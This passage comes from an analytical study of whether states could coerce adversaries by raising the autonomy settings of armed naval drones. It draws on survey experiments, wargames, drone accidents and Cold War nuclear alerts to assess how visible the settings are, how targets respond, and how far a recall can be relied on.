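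Deception weakens the evidence further. Suppose radio traffic falls 80 per cent of the time under a high setting and 40 per cent of the time under a low one. If governments on a low setting fake the fall in half the cases where it would not otherwise occur, the 40 per cent rises to 70. Seeing the fall then raises the target's belief that the setting is high only from 30 to about 33 per cent. If governments on a high setting instead suppress the fall in half the cases where it would occur, it becomes equally common under both settings, and the target learns nothing from it.

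The threat may also weaken over time. Suppose the chance of an unintended engagement is 5 per cent a day under the high setting and 0.5 per cent under the low one. Ten days without an engagement would lower the target's belief in a high setting from 30 to about 21 per cent and, if the risks attached to each setting stay the same, the perceived risk to 2.5 per cent. The most convincing evidence of a high setting would be an unintended engagement, which could itself start the war. An engagement during those ten days would raise the belief to about 78 per cent and the perceived risk to about 6.5 per cent, enough to make the target yield in this simple model.

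These results depend heavily on the 30 per cent starting belief. A suspicious government that started at 60 per cent would reach 75 per cent after the first quiet radio and perceive a risk of more than 6 per cent, even if the real setting was low. Soviet experience with VRYAN, a computer program for detecting signs of an American surprise attack, shows how such suspicion can grow. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' view that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority. The program's assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears. A coercing state facing such a government might create a strong impression of danger without changing its setting, but it would have little control over the strength of that impression.

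### The secret alert of October 1969

Even bomber flights can fail to convey a government's message. The B-52 flights that Richard Nixon ordered in October 1969 came at the end of a wider nuclear alert. In the two weeks before them, American commands had cancelled training flights to keep more aircraft ready, restricted some radio communications and watched Soviet ships more closely. The White House wanted Soviet intelligence to notice these steps but did not want to alarm the public, so it announced nothing. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, explain the alert as a test of Nixon's "madman theory", meant to signal that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam.

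Soviet intelligence very probably detected at least part of the activity, since it routinely watched American bombers and naval forces. It is much less clear how Soviet leaders interpreted it. They did not give Nixon the help he wanted over Vietnam, and there is no firm evidence that they connected the alert with his demands. They could plausibly have read it as a warning against attacking China, since Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that year. Some historians have since suggested that Washington intended it that way.

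American officers also altered the signal Nixon meant to send Moscow. *Madman Nuclear Alert* recounts that they resisted or ignored some of his orders, carried out others only in part, and implemented some more vigorously than others, in ways that suited their own organisations. A Soviet analyst who treated every movement as a message from Nixon would have mistaken some of his commanders' preferences for his intentions. Software would remove some of this distortion, but people with their own priorities would still carry out the visible steps around the drones, such as moving ships or closing an area.

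FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was not briefed on the alert's purpose. Decades later, State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not give a definitive account of it. Soviet analysts had far less information. But Nixon could have told Moscow privately what the alert was for, so the episode is better evidence against unexplained signals than against visible ones. A coercing state that loosened its drones' autonomy setting could state its demand openly, but it would still have to prove that the change was real, which was not a problem with nuclear-armed bombers.

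### Marking, disclosure and verification

States could try to make the setting visible. CNAS suggests marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that indicate their level of autonomy, and compares this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing a real missile, whereas a navy can switch on a warning light whatever the software is doing. CNAS acknowledges that markings work only where states have strong reasons to tell the truth. Two navies trying to avoid a collision have such reasons, but a state trying to frighten its adversary has a reason to display the highest level without changing the software.

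A truthful marking could also mislead. A drone may navigate by itself, need approval to fire at boats and need none to fire at missiles, so a single light could not show all three settings. CNAS notes that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and caused accidents, and a foreign captain would know much less about those systems. A captain who wrongly took a light to mean that a person was in control might sail closer to the drone than he would to an unmarked one.

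A state could instead disclose the setting privately. In his 2026 article, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow, for sharing information about deployments of AI-enabled systems. CNAS had earlier suggested a similar agreement that could include a hotline. A coercing state might use such a channel to tell the target that its drones had moved to human veto. Lying there would hurt the state somewhat more than lying in public, because it might need the other side to believe it during the next accident. But the channel would exist to prevent accidental war, and the other members might not tolerate a state using it to advertise that it had raised that risk.

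Militaries have practical reasons not to tell an adversary more than this. The details that would make a claim convincing, such as the conditions for firing, would also help an enemy evade the weapon. Sharing test methods could help the other side build more reliable weapons. The United States encourages other countries to conduct legal reviews of new weapons but, as CNAS points out, does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. It is therefore unlikely to show outsiders its targeting software.

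Formal verification would be harder still. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* reports Horowitz's view that arms control for these weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques." Inspectors can count missiles and recount them later, but if they examined a drone's software in port, the navy could load a different version after they left. A state could give the target a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would later prove which file the state had committed to. It would not prove that the drones at sea were running that file unless tamper-resistant hardware in each drone confirmed it.

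Records of what each drone did could help investigators after an incident. Leys discusses a proposal from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, for a "black box" that would explain a system's actions. He thinks it would be of limited use once a malfunction had led to conflict. In one of his scenarios, the first clash destroys both machines and their logs. Even if a log survived, it would come too late to help the target judge its risk when deciding whether to yield.

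Rules about outward behaviour avoid some of these problems, because the other side can see whether a drone obeys them even if it can't see the code. Two states might agree that drones allowed to fire without approval must stay five kilometres away from crewed ships. A drone that came closer would either need human approval to fire or be breaking the agreement. CNAS warns that such rules fail when a state gains too much by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China have signed agreements on air and sea encounters, including one in 2014, yet incidents between them have continued.

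The most convincing approach may be to build the setting into hardware instead of software. CNAS notes that states could reserve certain platforms for certain behaviour, as some air forces do with nuclear-capable aircraft. A navy could build one type of drone that physically cannot fire without an operator's signal and another, with a different hull, that has no receiver for one. If inspectors had examined both types before the crisis, the target could estimate the setting by counting the hulls of each type, and the coercing state could raise the risk by sending out more of the second. The coercing state would lose much of the fine control that made software attractive and would have to let a rival's inspectors examine its drones in peacetime.

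## How adversaries respond to a visible rise in autonomy

A target state that notices the drones' increased autonomy and believes it is real can back down, give its own machines more autonomy, attack the drones, or carry on and accept the danger. No government is known to have faced this choice, so the evidence comes mainly from survey experiments and wargames.

### A nuclear threat that a computer would carry out

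Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British citizens and members of Parliament how Britain should respond to a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Every respondent first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but didn't mention nuclear weapons. He also said that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

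Respondents then read a second version in which Putin said that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. About half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the attack. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automatic case, they also confirmed that the system was on.

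Among 800 citizens surveyed in September 2023, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35 per cent in the version without an explicit nuclear threat and 56 per cent in the version with one. The threat also reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 per cent and made respondents less willing to give Estonia military help that Putin had not forbidden.

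Adding automation to an explicit threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. It also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed within Putin's limits, by more than 13 points.

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They left that statement out of a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant. Part of the first result may therefore have depended on the belief that Putin had given up control, as Schelling would have expected.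 An autonomy setting that an officer can lower with one order might be less frightening than one that nobody can change.

In October 2024 the same researchers put the scenario to 117 MPs, who read both explicit threats in random order after the ambiguous one.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Putin decides | Launch is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
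| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a mistaken launch if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat hardly changed MPs' estimates of how likely nuclear use was, and it had no significant effect on their fear of accidents. Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automatic than when Putin would decide, a difference of about ten people in this sample.

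### Why MPs might yield to a risk they thought no greater

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer would decide, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. In the simple model used earlier, this uncertainty should make no difference. An MP who puts the chance of nuclear use at exactly 39 per cent expects the same average loss as one who thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 68 per cent. The explanation works only if people dislike not knowing the odds, as many do.

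If MPs gave way because the idea of a machine making the decision was strange to them, and not because of the size of the risk, a graduated threat would be less effective. The first announcement of automation might produce most of the effect, so a coercing state that loosened its drones' limits in five further steps would add danger but little pressure.

The other explanation is that MPs thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automatic system. The experiment did not test either explanation.

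The fear of accidents raises a separate problem, because a danger that remains after the target complies gives it no reason to comply. When Putin kept the decision, MPs thought nuclear use was 12.2 points more likely if NATO crossed the line than if it did not. Under the automatic threat, the difference was 10.9 points. In the first public study, automation also raised the perceived risk by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line. On these averages, automation did not increase the perceived added danger of defying Russia rather than giving way, although respondents probably did not subtract one answer from the other.

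Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents could still encourage a target to back down. That could happen if backing down got the system switched off, but Putin's threat included no such offer. A state that wanted fear of its drones' mistakes to pressure a target would have to make that offer.

### From automatic launch to a drone patrol

A coercing state's main obstacle is convincing the target that the change is real. The experiment removed this obstacle by having respondents learn from their own intelligence services that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz, who ran the experiment, argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a target need not be certain, and that a leader who publicly claims to have automated a launch system puts his reputation behind the claim. But their experiment did not vary how sure respondents were. If people reacted in proportion to their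 belief, a 9-point effect at full certainty would shrink to about 4 points in a government that was 46 per cent sure, as in the earlier radio-traffic example.

The threat was also a tripwire rather than a graduated threat: if NATO crossed the line, the machine would launch. The weapon was nuclear too, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that conventionally armed drones are far less destructive. Respondents who fear a computer-controlled nuclear missile may not be swayed much by a computer-controlled machine gun.

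The percentages also do not fit easily into the range of risks calculated for the strait. If the seven-point scale starts at 1, an average of 3.0 means MPs still leaned towards defying a threat they thought had a 39 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use. In the simple model, defiance would make sense only if the disaster were less than about 2.6 times as bad as losing the prize. It seems more likely that survey respondents do not weigh risks the way the model assumes.

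The researchers describe changes of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest." The study is good evidence that automation can make some people more willing to yield when they already believe in it, but weak evidence about how a cabinet would respond to a drone patrol that had gone from setting 3 to setting 4. A closer test would vary the number of steps and the quality of the intelligence. It could use the method in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes crisis games in 2023 that randomly varied what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI.

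### Players who used autonomy as a signal

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame in which players could change how autonomous their forces were, and published it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, as Wong describes it in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems.

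During the conflict in RAND's wargame, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. RAND's main findings describe what the players intended, but not whether their rivals understood the signal. A rival could read the same setting as preparation for an attack, or as an ordinary precaution by a navy that expects to be attacked.

The speed of the machines also led to escalation that the players had not intended or expected and could not manage. Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but the fighting killed people, and by Wong's account "it was a different game after that." A coercing state would want its adversary to fear such escalation, but in the game it endangered everyone, including the players who had chosen the settings.

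RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This matters for compellence because compliance may start with small movements. In the strait example, a patrol boat ordered to withdraw might have to pass within 500 metres of a drone on its way home. A human captain might recognise that the boat was withdrawing, but a drone at setting 4 could treat its approach as hostile and fire on a crew that was complying with the demand.

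Other players with a similar choice have been more cautious. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account of a 2025 Taiwan crisis game at the Hoover Institution, describes a debate within the team playing China's military leadership over an AI system that could respond to an American attack faster than any human. The system might have gained them seconds to save ships, but it was 95 per cent accurate in tests and had never been used in combat. The team decided that a person must give the final order, and the crisis still got worse. In this account, they weighed speed against reliability but did not discuss what the Americans would infer from a looser setting.

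A single wargame can show that a response is possible, but not how often it would happen. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) list the small number of runs, uncontrolled variables, and players' bias towards action as limitations. The bias towards action is a particular problem here because a real target state might wait, and a player who has set aside a day for a wargame is less likely to do so.

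### Shooting at machines

A target state that does not want to yield may decide to destroy the drones, and it has some reason to think it can do so safely. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had groups of national security professionals respond to the simulated shooting down of an American military aircraft. He randomly told some groups that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept everything else the same. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

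Iran's downing of an American drone in the Gulf fits this pattern. On 20 June 2019, when relations between the two countries were already tense, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war mainly to the aircraft having no crew. But the restraint also depended on Donald Trump changing his mind. He said afterwards that he had approved strikes and called them off at the last moment because the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

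Leys writes that destroyed machines "do not have grieving families" and compares two episodes from 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused a public outcry in the United States, but China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December drew little reaction.

An uncrewed patrol is therefore less frightening than it looks. If the coercing state will not retaliate for a lost drone, the target can sink several to test its response. RAND also concluded from its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A coercing state that wants more shared risk might do better to keep sailors in the patrol, though it would then be risking their lives.

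Lin-Greenberg's teams, however, had time to think before they responded. From setting 3 onwards, the drones in the strait may fire at whatever attacks them unless an operator stops them in time, so a target that sank one could lose boats and crews to the others within seconds. Human restraint over lost machines therefore protects the target much better when people control the remaining machines. This is probably the clearest way more autonomy could increase the danger to a target, and it applies mainly to a target that attacks first.

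Lin-Greenberg also finds a moral hazard. Leaders send drones into confrontations where they would not risk a crew, so clashes become more frequent, though usually less severe. After many incidents with its adversary's drones that have few serious consequences, a state could grow less afraid of the patrol.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, examines the opposite case, in which the machine kills people. In its game, 107 national security experts dealt with a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The players chose whether an AI-enabled weapon could fire automatically or only help with targeting. The weapon then misfired and killed Chinese personnel, and the researchers varied how China responded. The misfire resembles the accident that adjustable autonomy would rely on, but the players were managing their own side's mistake, not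 deciding whether to give in to someone else's threat.

The researchers also had language models play the game. The models agreed with the experts to a considerable extent but made some significantly different choices. Thousands of simulated games would therefore be a poor substitute for evidence about how human leaders respond when a machine kills their sailors.

### Matching the increase

A target can also respond by increasing its own use of autonomous forces. In Leys's scenario set in a disputed air defence zone, an American F-35 fighter is on patrol with four autonomous drones when a Chinese drone flies close to them. One of the American drones classifies it as a danger to the pilot and, unable to fire safely, rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more autonomous patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less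 dangerous, because nobody has died and neither public demands revenge.

His argument about the danger is weaker once both sides have added machines. He acknowledges that neither side would fully know what the other's drones can do or how their software would interact. The added risk could then be larger than either government expected, as the earlier formula for two raised settings illustrated.

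A target with its own armed drones could match a rise in autonomy the same afternoon by changing a software setting, without mobilising reserves or risking pilots. Suppose the coercing state's patrol creates a 6 per cent risk of disaster over the whole crisis, and the target's patrol adds an equal and independent risk. The total is then about 11.6 per cent. If the coercing state takes this response as a sign of resolve and lowers its estimate of the chance that the target will yield from 60 to 40 per cent, the highest risk it should accept falls from 7.9 to 3.5 per cent. The total risk is now more than three times that limit, so the coercing state should back down.

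A target that matched the increase would be taking a large risk too. With the payoffs in the example, it should yield at a risk of 5 per cent, so it should not create one of 11.6 per cent. Only a tougher government would really match the increase, so matching it would show resolve. A weaker government might pretend to match it, since the target can bluff about its software as easily as the coercing state can. The risk could then be mostly imaginary, or both sides could have really raised it while each thought the other was bluffing.

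Some of an adversary's responses take years. In the first public study by Schwartz and Horowitz, explicit nuclear threats made Russia seem more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in British defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. The automatic threat did not have a significantly larger effect than the human-controlled one, perhaps because opinion could not shift much further. As the researchers note, these reactions would hurt the threatening state after the crisis, while any concession would come at once. A leader who expects to be out of office by then may not care about the later harm.

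Leys expects a similar reaction from states that only observe the crisis. China's military began to modernise after American precision weapons overwhelmed Iraq's forces in 1991, and a successful use of autonomous weapons could likewise lead other countries to build their own. A coercing state might use its drones to win a dispute over a strait, then face better drones in the next dispute.

The target can also prepare to fight. Schneider and two colleagues ran wargames in which some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of these groups did so, and that in one scenario 11 to 21 per cent of them chose to launch a nuclear attack. The players were not responding to raised autonomy, but a target that feared an automated force would have an obvious reason to look for weaknesses in its software, and a way in might make an attack seem safer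 than a concession.

### Blaming the machine

Autonomy could also make it easier for either side to step back. In Leys's scenario, Russia says its air defences may have shot down the Turkish jet by mistake, and Turkey demands military action from its American ally. The United States does not want a war and can use the Russian explanation, true or not, to ask for inspections and the withdrawal of the batteries instead. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. He adds that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility.

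Blaming the software for a wrongful shot makes the shot less likely to lead to war. This is welcome, but it also weakens the threat, because a target that expects both governments to use this excuse has less to fear from the software's mistakes.

The coercing state would also struggle to use the excuse. To put pressure on the target, it has to let the target know that it has deliberately made its drones more likely to fire. After a drone has killed twelve sailors, the state cannot call their deaths an unforeseeable fault as convincingly as a state that never made the threat could.

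Johnson suggests that a leader may lose less face by stepping back when the danger comes from outside both governments. In the earlier model, a humiliation as bad as losing the strait raised the target's limit from 5 to 10 per cent, above the coercing state's limit of 7.9 per cent, and left no usable range. If the role of the machines halved the humiliation, the target would yield at 7.5 per cent, which would leave a very narrow usable range between 7.5 and 7.9 per cent.

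Schwartz and Horowitz's second explanation for their results among MPs would support this. But the danger in the strait differs from an outside threat such as a storm, because one government chose the drones' setting and will change it only for a concession. A leader who gives way could tell voters that he was refusing to let a computer start a war, but his opponents could reply that he had given in to the people who programmed it.

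How the coercing state acts may decide whether people believe the target withdrew for safety or under pressure. If the coercing state made its demand privately and both navies agreed to tighten their drones' rules, the target could present its withdrawal as a safety measure. Publicly announcing each new autonomy setting would make the change easier to notice but would make that explanation much harder to give.

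### Whether the danger outweighs the leverage

Johnson does not think that saving face justifies the strategy. He accepts Schelling's reasoning about automatic threats but argues that AI-enabled warfare already adds more chance to a crisis than leaders can manage. False information spreads quickly, machines shorten the time for decisions, and a third party could hack a system or stage an attack in another country's name. A state that gives its forces more autonomy adds to the risk from these other sources, which it does not control.

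Johnson writes that leaders under attack want revenge even when it gains them nothing. A group that suffers one isolated attack tends to blame the whole of the other side, and its leaders' own angry speeches may leave them unable to compromise. A coercing state has to show both that it will stand firm and that it will hold its fire for now. Johnson expects the adversary to miss the second message, because machine speed leaves little time for careful diplomacy and frightened people read ambiguous acts as hostile.

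In a separate article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, he tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making will probably increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. He writes that whether this risk stabilises or destabilises a crisis depends on a state's relative strength and the fear it instils in its adversary. A strong state that raised its forces' autonomy might therefore win a concession from a frightened but secure adversary, but could provoke an attack from one that feared for its survival.

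Johnson's mostly deductive evidence does not fully support his conclusion that the risks leave no likely bargaining benefit, and the results among MPs suggest that automation can bring some benefit. But the two positions are compatible if the benefit is small and the added danger is large. Suppose the shift among MPs carried over to a whole government, so that automation raised the chance that the target yields from 60 to 69 per cent. In the strait example, a threat with a 6 per cent risk was worth about 0.14 to the coercing state before automation. Automation would leave that state better off only if the real risk stayed below about 9.3 per cent. If automation doubled the risk to 12 per cent, the threat's value would be slightly negative.

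## Whether the setting can be lowered again

If the target yields, the coercing state must be able to tighten its drones' rules again, as the last premise requires. That involves three kinds of reversal:

- Technical reversal: the order reaches every drone, and every drone obeys it.
- Organisational reversal: commanders and crews go back to working as they did before the crisis.
- Strategic reversal: both governments are willing to lower their settings, because neither fears that going first will look weak or leave it open to attack.

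A state may be able to lower the setting but unwilling to do it. For example, a navy might be able to reach all 40 of its drones within a minute, but its government might refuse to send the order because the other side's drones are still on a high-autonomy setting.

### Getting the order to every drone

According to the earliest account, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel during a US Navy test in a Californian harbour on 23 June 2025 when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and overturned it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. The Navy's preliminary explanation was an "inadvertent command", and its spokesperson would not say whether a person or a technical fault was behind it. Hehir (2026) appears to describe the same accident in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing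 Our Ability to Control It*, where she writes that a "rogue drone" capsized a tugboat after escaping human control for only three minutes. DefenseScoop's account does not mention three minutes or a drone that ignored an order to stop.

TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles* carries a later Reuters report of a second accident, in which one drone boat stalled and another rammed it and vaulted over its deck. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software that controlled them. Neither boat is known to have failed to respond to a recall order. But such an order might have to pass through the same software and could fail there too.

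The evidence of drones losing contact altogether is better. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off two dozen uncrewed Navy boats off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), another Reuters report. Starlink had already had problems in tests that April, when operators were controlling several boats and aircraft at once. An hour without contact adds little risk by itself, since a patrol with a 1 per cent daily risk of disaster has only about a 0.04 per cent risk in an hour. But the outage hit every boat at once, so a navy can't assume that it will lose contact with only a few at a time.

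Jamming can last much longer than an outage, because the target state decides when it ends. A target that wants to yield could switch off its jammers to let the recall order through. But it may not dare to while the drones are still on a loose setting, because the jammers are part of its defence.

The drones must also reject false orders, or the target could send them home itself. Stricter checks make orders harder to forge but also make a drone more likely to reject a real recall, for instance because its codes are out of date.

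Lowering the setting will not stop every weapon already fired. Operators can call off certain loitering munitions during an attack, but many anti-ship missiles accept no orders after launch. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers 90 kilometres in about five minutes, and during that time a government could know that a disaster was coming but be unable to prevent it. At setting 3 in the naval example, drones fire eight seconds after identifying a target, so a recall order that takes 30 seconds to arrive will be too late for any engagement already under way.

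People can also cause delays. In November 2013 a Navy drone struck the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* during training, breached its hull and slightly injured some sailors. The Navy blamed human error and a malfunctioning control system. Claims Journal (2014) reports that the Navy's investigation found that staff in the control tower ashore were slow to react.

The US Department of Defense's current directive calls for autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon can't do this, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), an analyst of autonomous weapons, notes that the limit on area is new, and that testing and training once had to "ensure" such behaviour but now need only "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

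The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's policy went further by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. That rule applied to weapons whose targets an operator selects, so it would not clearly have covered a drone at setting 5, which is allowed to choose its own.

### The risk that remains after a recall

Suppose the patrol's 40 drones together create a 1 per cent risk of disaster a day. The coercing state orders a recall, but eight of the drones are out of contact for the next ten days. If every drone contributes equally to the risk, those eight still create a risk of 0.2 per cent a day after the other 32 have turned back. Over the ten days, their total risk is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2 per cent.

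Lack of fuel alone would not force a drone home within ten days, though that is a long time for one to stay out. Marine Link's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* carries a manufacturer's announcement that one of its boats spent eight days at sea, averaging just over four knots. The company claims a range of more than 2,400 nautical miles, which would take over three weeks at that speed. It does not say that the boat was ever out of contact.

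The 2 per cent figure could easily be wrong. If the missing drones regained contact one by one over the ten days, it would fall to about 1 per cent. If they were three times as dangerous as the others because no operator could veto their shots, it would rise to nearly 6 per cent. If a shared failure had a one-in-five chance of making the whole force unreachable for ten days, the average would still be about 2 per cent, but the recall would either work completely or leave a risk of nearly 10 per cent.

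A remaining risk of 2 per cent may sound tolerable, yet it weakens the threat on both sides, because the target gets less for yielding and the coercing state gains less from winning. Let r be the risk that remains after the target yields and the coercing state orders the recall. The target should now yield only if

q > (v + rD) / (v + D),

and the coercing state should accept a risk only if

q < p((1 − r)g − rD′) / ((1 − p)D′).

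In the strait example, with a 60 per cent chance that the target yields, the usable range shrinks quickly:

| Time the eight drones stay out of contact | Remaining risk | Lowest risk that makes the target yield | Highest risk the coercing state should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 3 days | 0.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 5 days | 1.0% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 days | 2.0% | 6.9% | 4.8% |

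The range disappears if the drones stay out of contact for a little under six days. If both governments can foresee an imperfect recall, it can therefore undermine the threat from the start. If only the coercing state knows that it cannot reach every drone, it might still win the concession and then be unable to keep its promise.

### Alerts that outlast the crisis

Recalling the drones does not by itself return the people around them to their earlier habits. There is no record of a military doing this with an autonomous force, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear alerts. In a 1985 study of American alerts, the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the forces did not always do what political leaders wanted. In May 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, wanted a quiet check of military communications during a summit in Paris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a much higher alert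 than he intended, and it soon became public. Officers also distorted Nixon's 1969 alert, as described earlier.

Forces can come down from an alert unevenly, as they did in October 1973. Near the end of that month's Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned Washington that he might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. On the night of 24 October, senior American officials put forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, a level above normal peacetime readiness. The next day Moscow accepted a United Nations force without Soviet or American troops, and American commands began returning to normal over the following days.

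The US Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean did not stand down until 17 November. Before that, the Soviet squadron shadowing it had grown to more than 90 ships and practised attacks on the American carriers. The two fleets were close enough to destroy each other with little warning, and they did not return to normal until three weeks after the dispute that caused the alert had largely ended.

The alert also led to accidents. In a later book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes how mechanics at a bomber base in Michigan set off an alarm while repairing it during the alert. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before an officer realised that the alarm was false. The longer an alert lasts, the more likely such mistakes become.

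Alerts may also reinforce each other. Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that each superpower's warning systems monitored the other's forces so closely that one side's precautions could trigger the other's. The first side would then detect and respond to those precautions. Both governments might think they were only protecting themselves, and each would find it hard to stand down while the other was still preparing. This is what people usually mean by an alert ratchet.

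The ratchet did not take hold in 1973. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the Kremlin leadership during the crisis, recalled that some of its members wanted to mobilise in response to the American alert, but Brezhnev chose to ignore the alert. No crisis is known to have put both superpowers' nuclear forces on their highest alert at the same time, so Bracken's argument, though sensible, is mostly an inference from how the warning systems worked. The risk could be greater between two drone forces, which might react to each other within seconds and leave no leader time to hold back as Brezhnev did.

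The mobilisations of 1914 are the usual historical warning, but historians disagree about what they prove. A. J. P. Taylor is associated with the view that war plans and railway timetables led governments into a war they might otherwise have avoided. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that leaders understood what mobilisation meant and went ahead anyway. Others, following Fritz Fischer, put most of the responsibility on German leaders who wanted a war or willingly risked one.

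Two attempts at reversal are relevant whichever view is right. On 29 July Nicholas II of Russia cancelled a general mobilisation he had just approved, and his ministers and generals persuaded him to restore it the next day. His chief of staff reportedly said he would smash his telephone once the order was restored, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation. On 1 August the German Kaiser tried to stop his army from entering Luxembourg, but a small advance party had already crossed the border. The party withdrew, and the invasion went ahead the next day.

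The comparison is weak on timing, because changing a drone's rules takes far less effort than sending millions of reservists home. It is stronger on motive, because officers who think a looser setting protects their ships may look for reasons to keep it. A commander who wanted to avoid a recall could let some drones go out of contact instead of smashing a telephone.

A drone that returns to its old rules has no memory of the crisis and no grudge, which is a clear advantage over a human crew. Its operators might change more. Horowitz describes automation bias, in which people who trust a system too much become less likely to look for its errors. After two weeks of watching drones identify targets correctly, operators could approve shots carelessly when their approval is required again. In an earlier example, operators who caught nine in ten of the software's errors left one wrongful shot every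 500 days. If they now caught only half, there would be one every 100 days, even though the official setting was the same as before.

### The commitment problem

Even a state whose recall works perfectly has to convince the target that it will send the recall order at the right moment. The target must believe both that the danger will continue if it refuses, so waiting is pointless, and that the danger will stop if it complies.

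Let s be the chance, as the target sees it, that the setting stays high if it refuses. Let b be the chance that the setting stays high even if it yields. If a high setting carries a total risk of q, the target should yield when

q(s(v + D) − bD) > v.

In the strait example, a 7 per cent risk is enough to make the target yield if it believes both promises completely. But the target should hold out if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the coercing state will give up first, or a one-in-three chance that the patrols will continue after the target yields. Smaller doubts can also combine, and a 15 per cent doubt about each promise is just enough to make the target hold out.

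Reducing one doubt tends to increase the other. A coercing state could give a hard-line admiral the codes for lowering the setting, which would make waiting less attractive to the target, but the target would then wonder whether the admiral would ever use them. Keeping the codes on the president's desk would have the opposite effect. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, so they will probably prefer to keep the codes with the president. CNAS warns that using autonomous systems in a crisis commits leaders to actions chosen in advance, even if they would rather do something else.

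One option would be to make the setting depend on what the target does. The drones could be programmed to operate under looser rules only while the target's patrol boats were inside the strait, and to require human approval again as soon as the boats left. The target could then reduce the danger itself by withdrawing the boats. But the drones would have to recognise that the boats were leaving, and the target would have to trust a rule it could not inspect.

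A target may also fear further demands. If it gives up its patrols to get the drones' autonomy lowered, the coercing state could raise the setting again a month later and demand a fishing ground. The fear is greater because the state can raise the setting within seconds. Moving the drones to a port three days' sailing away would reassure the target more, because it would have some warning before they came back.

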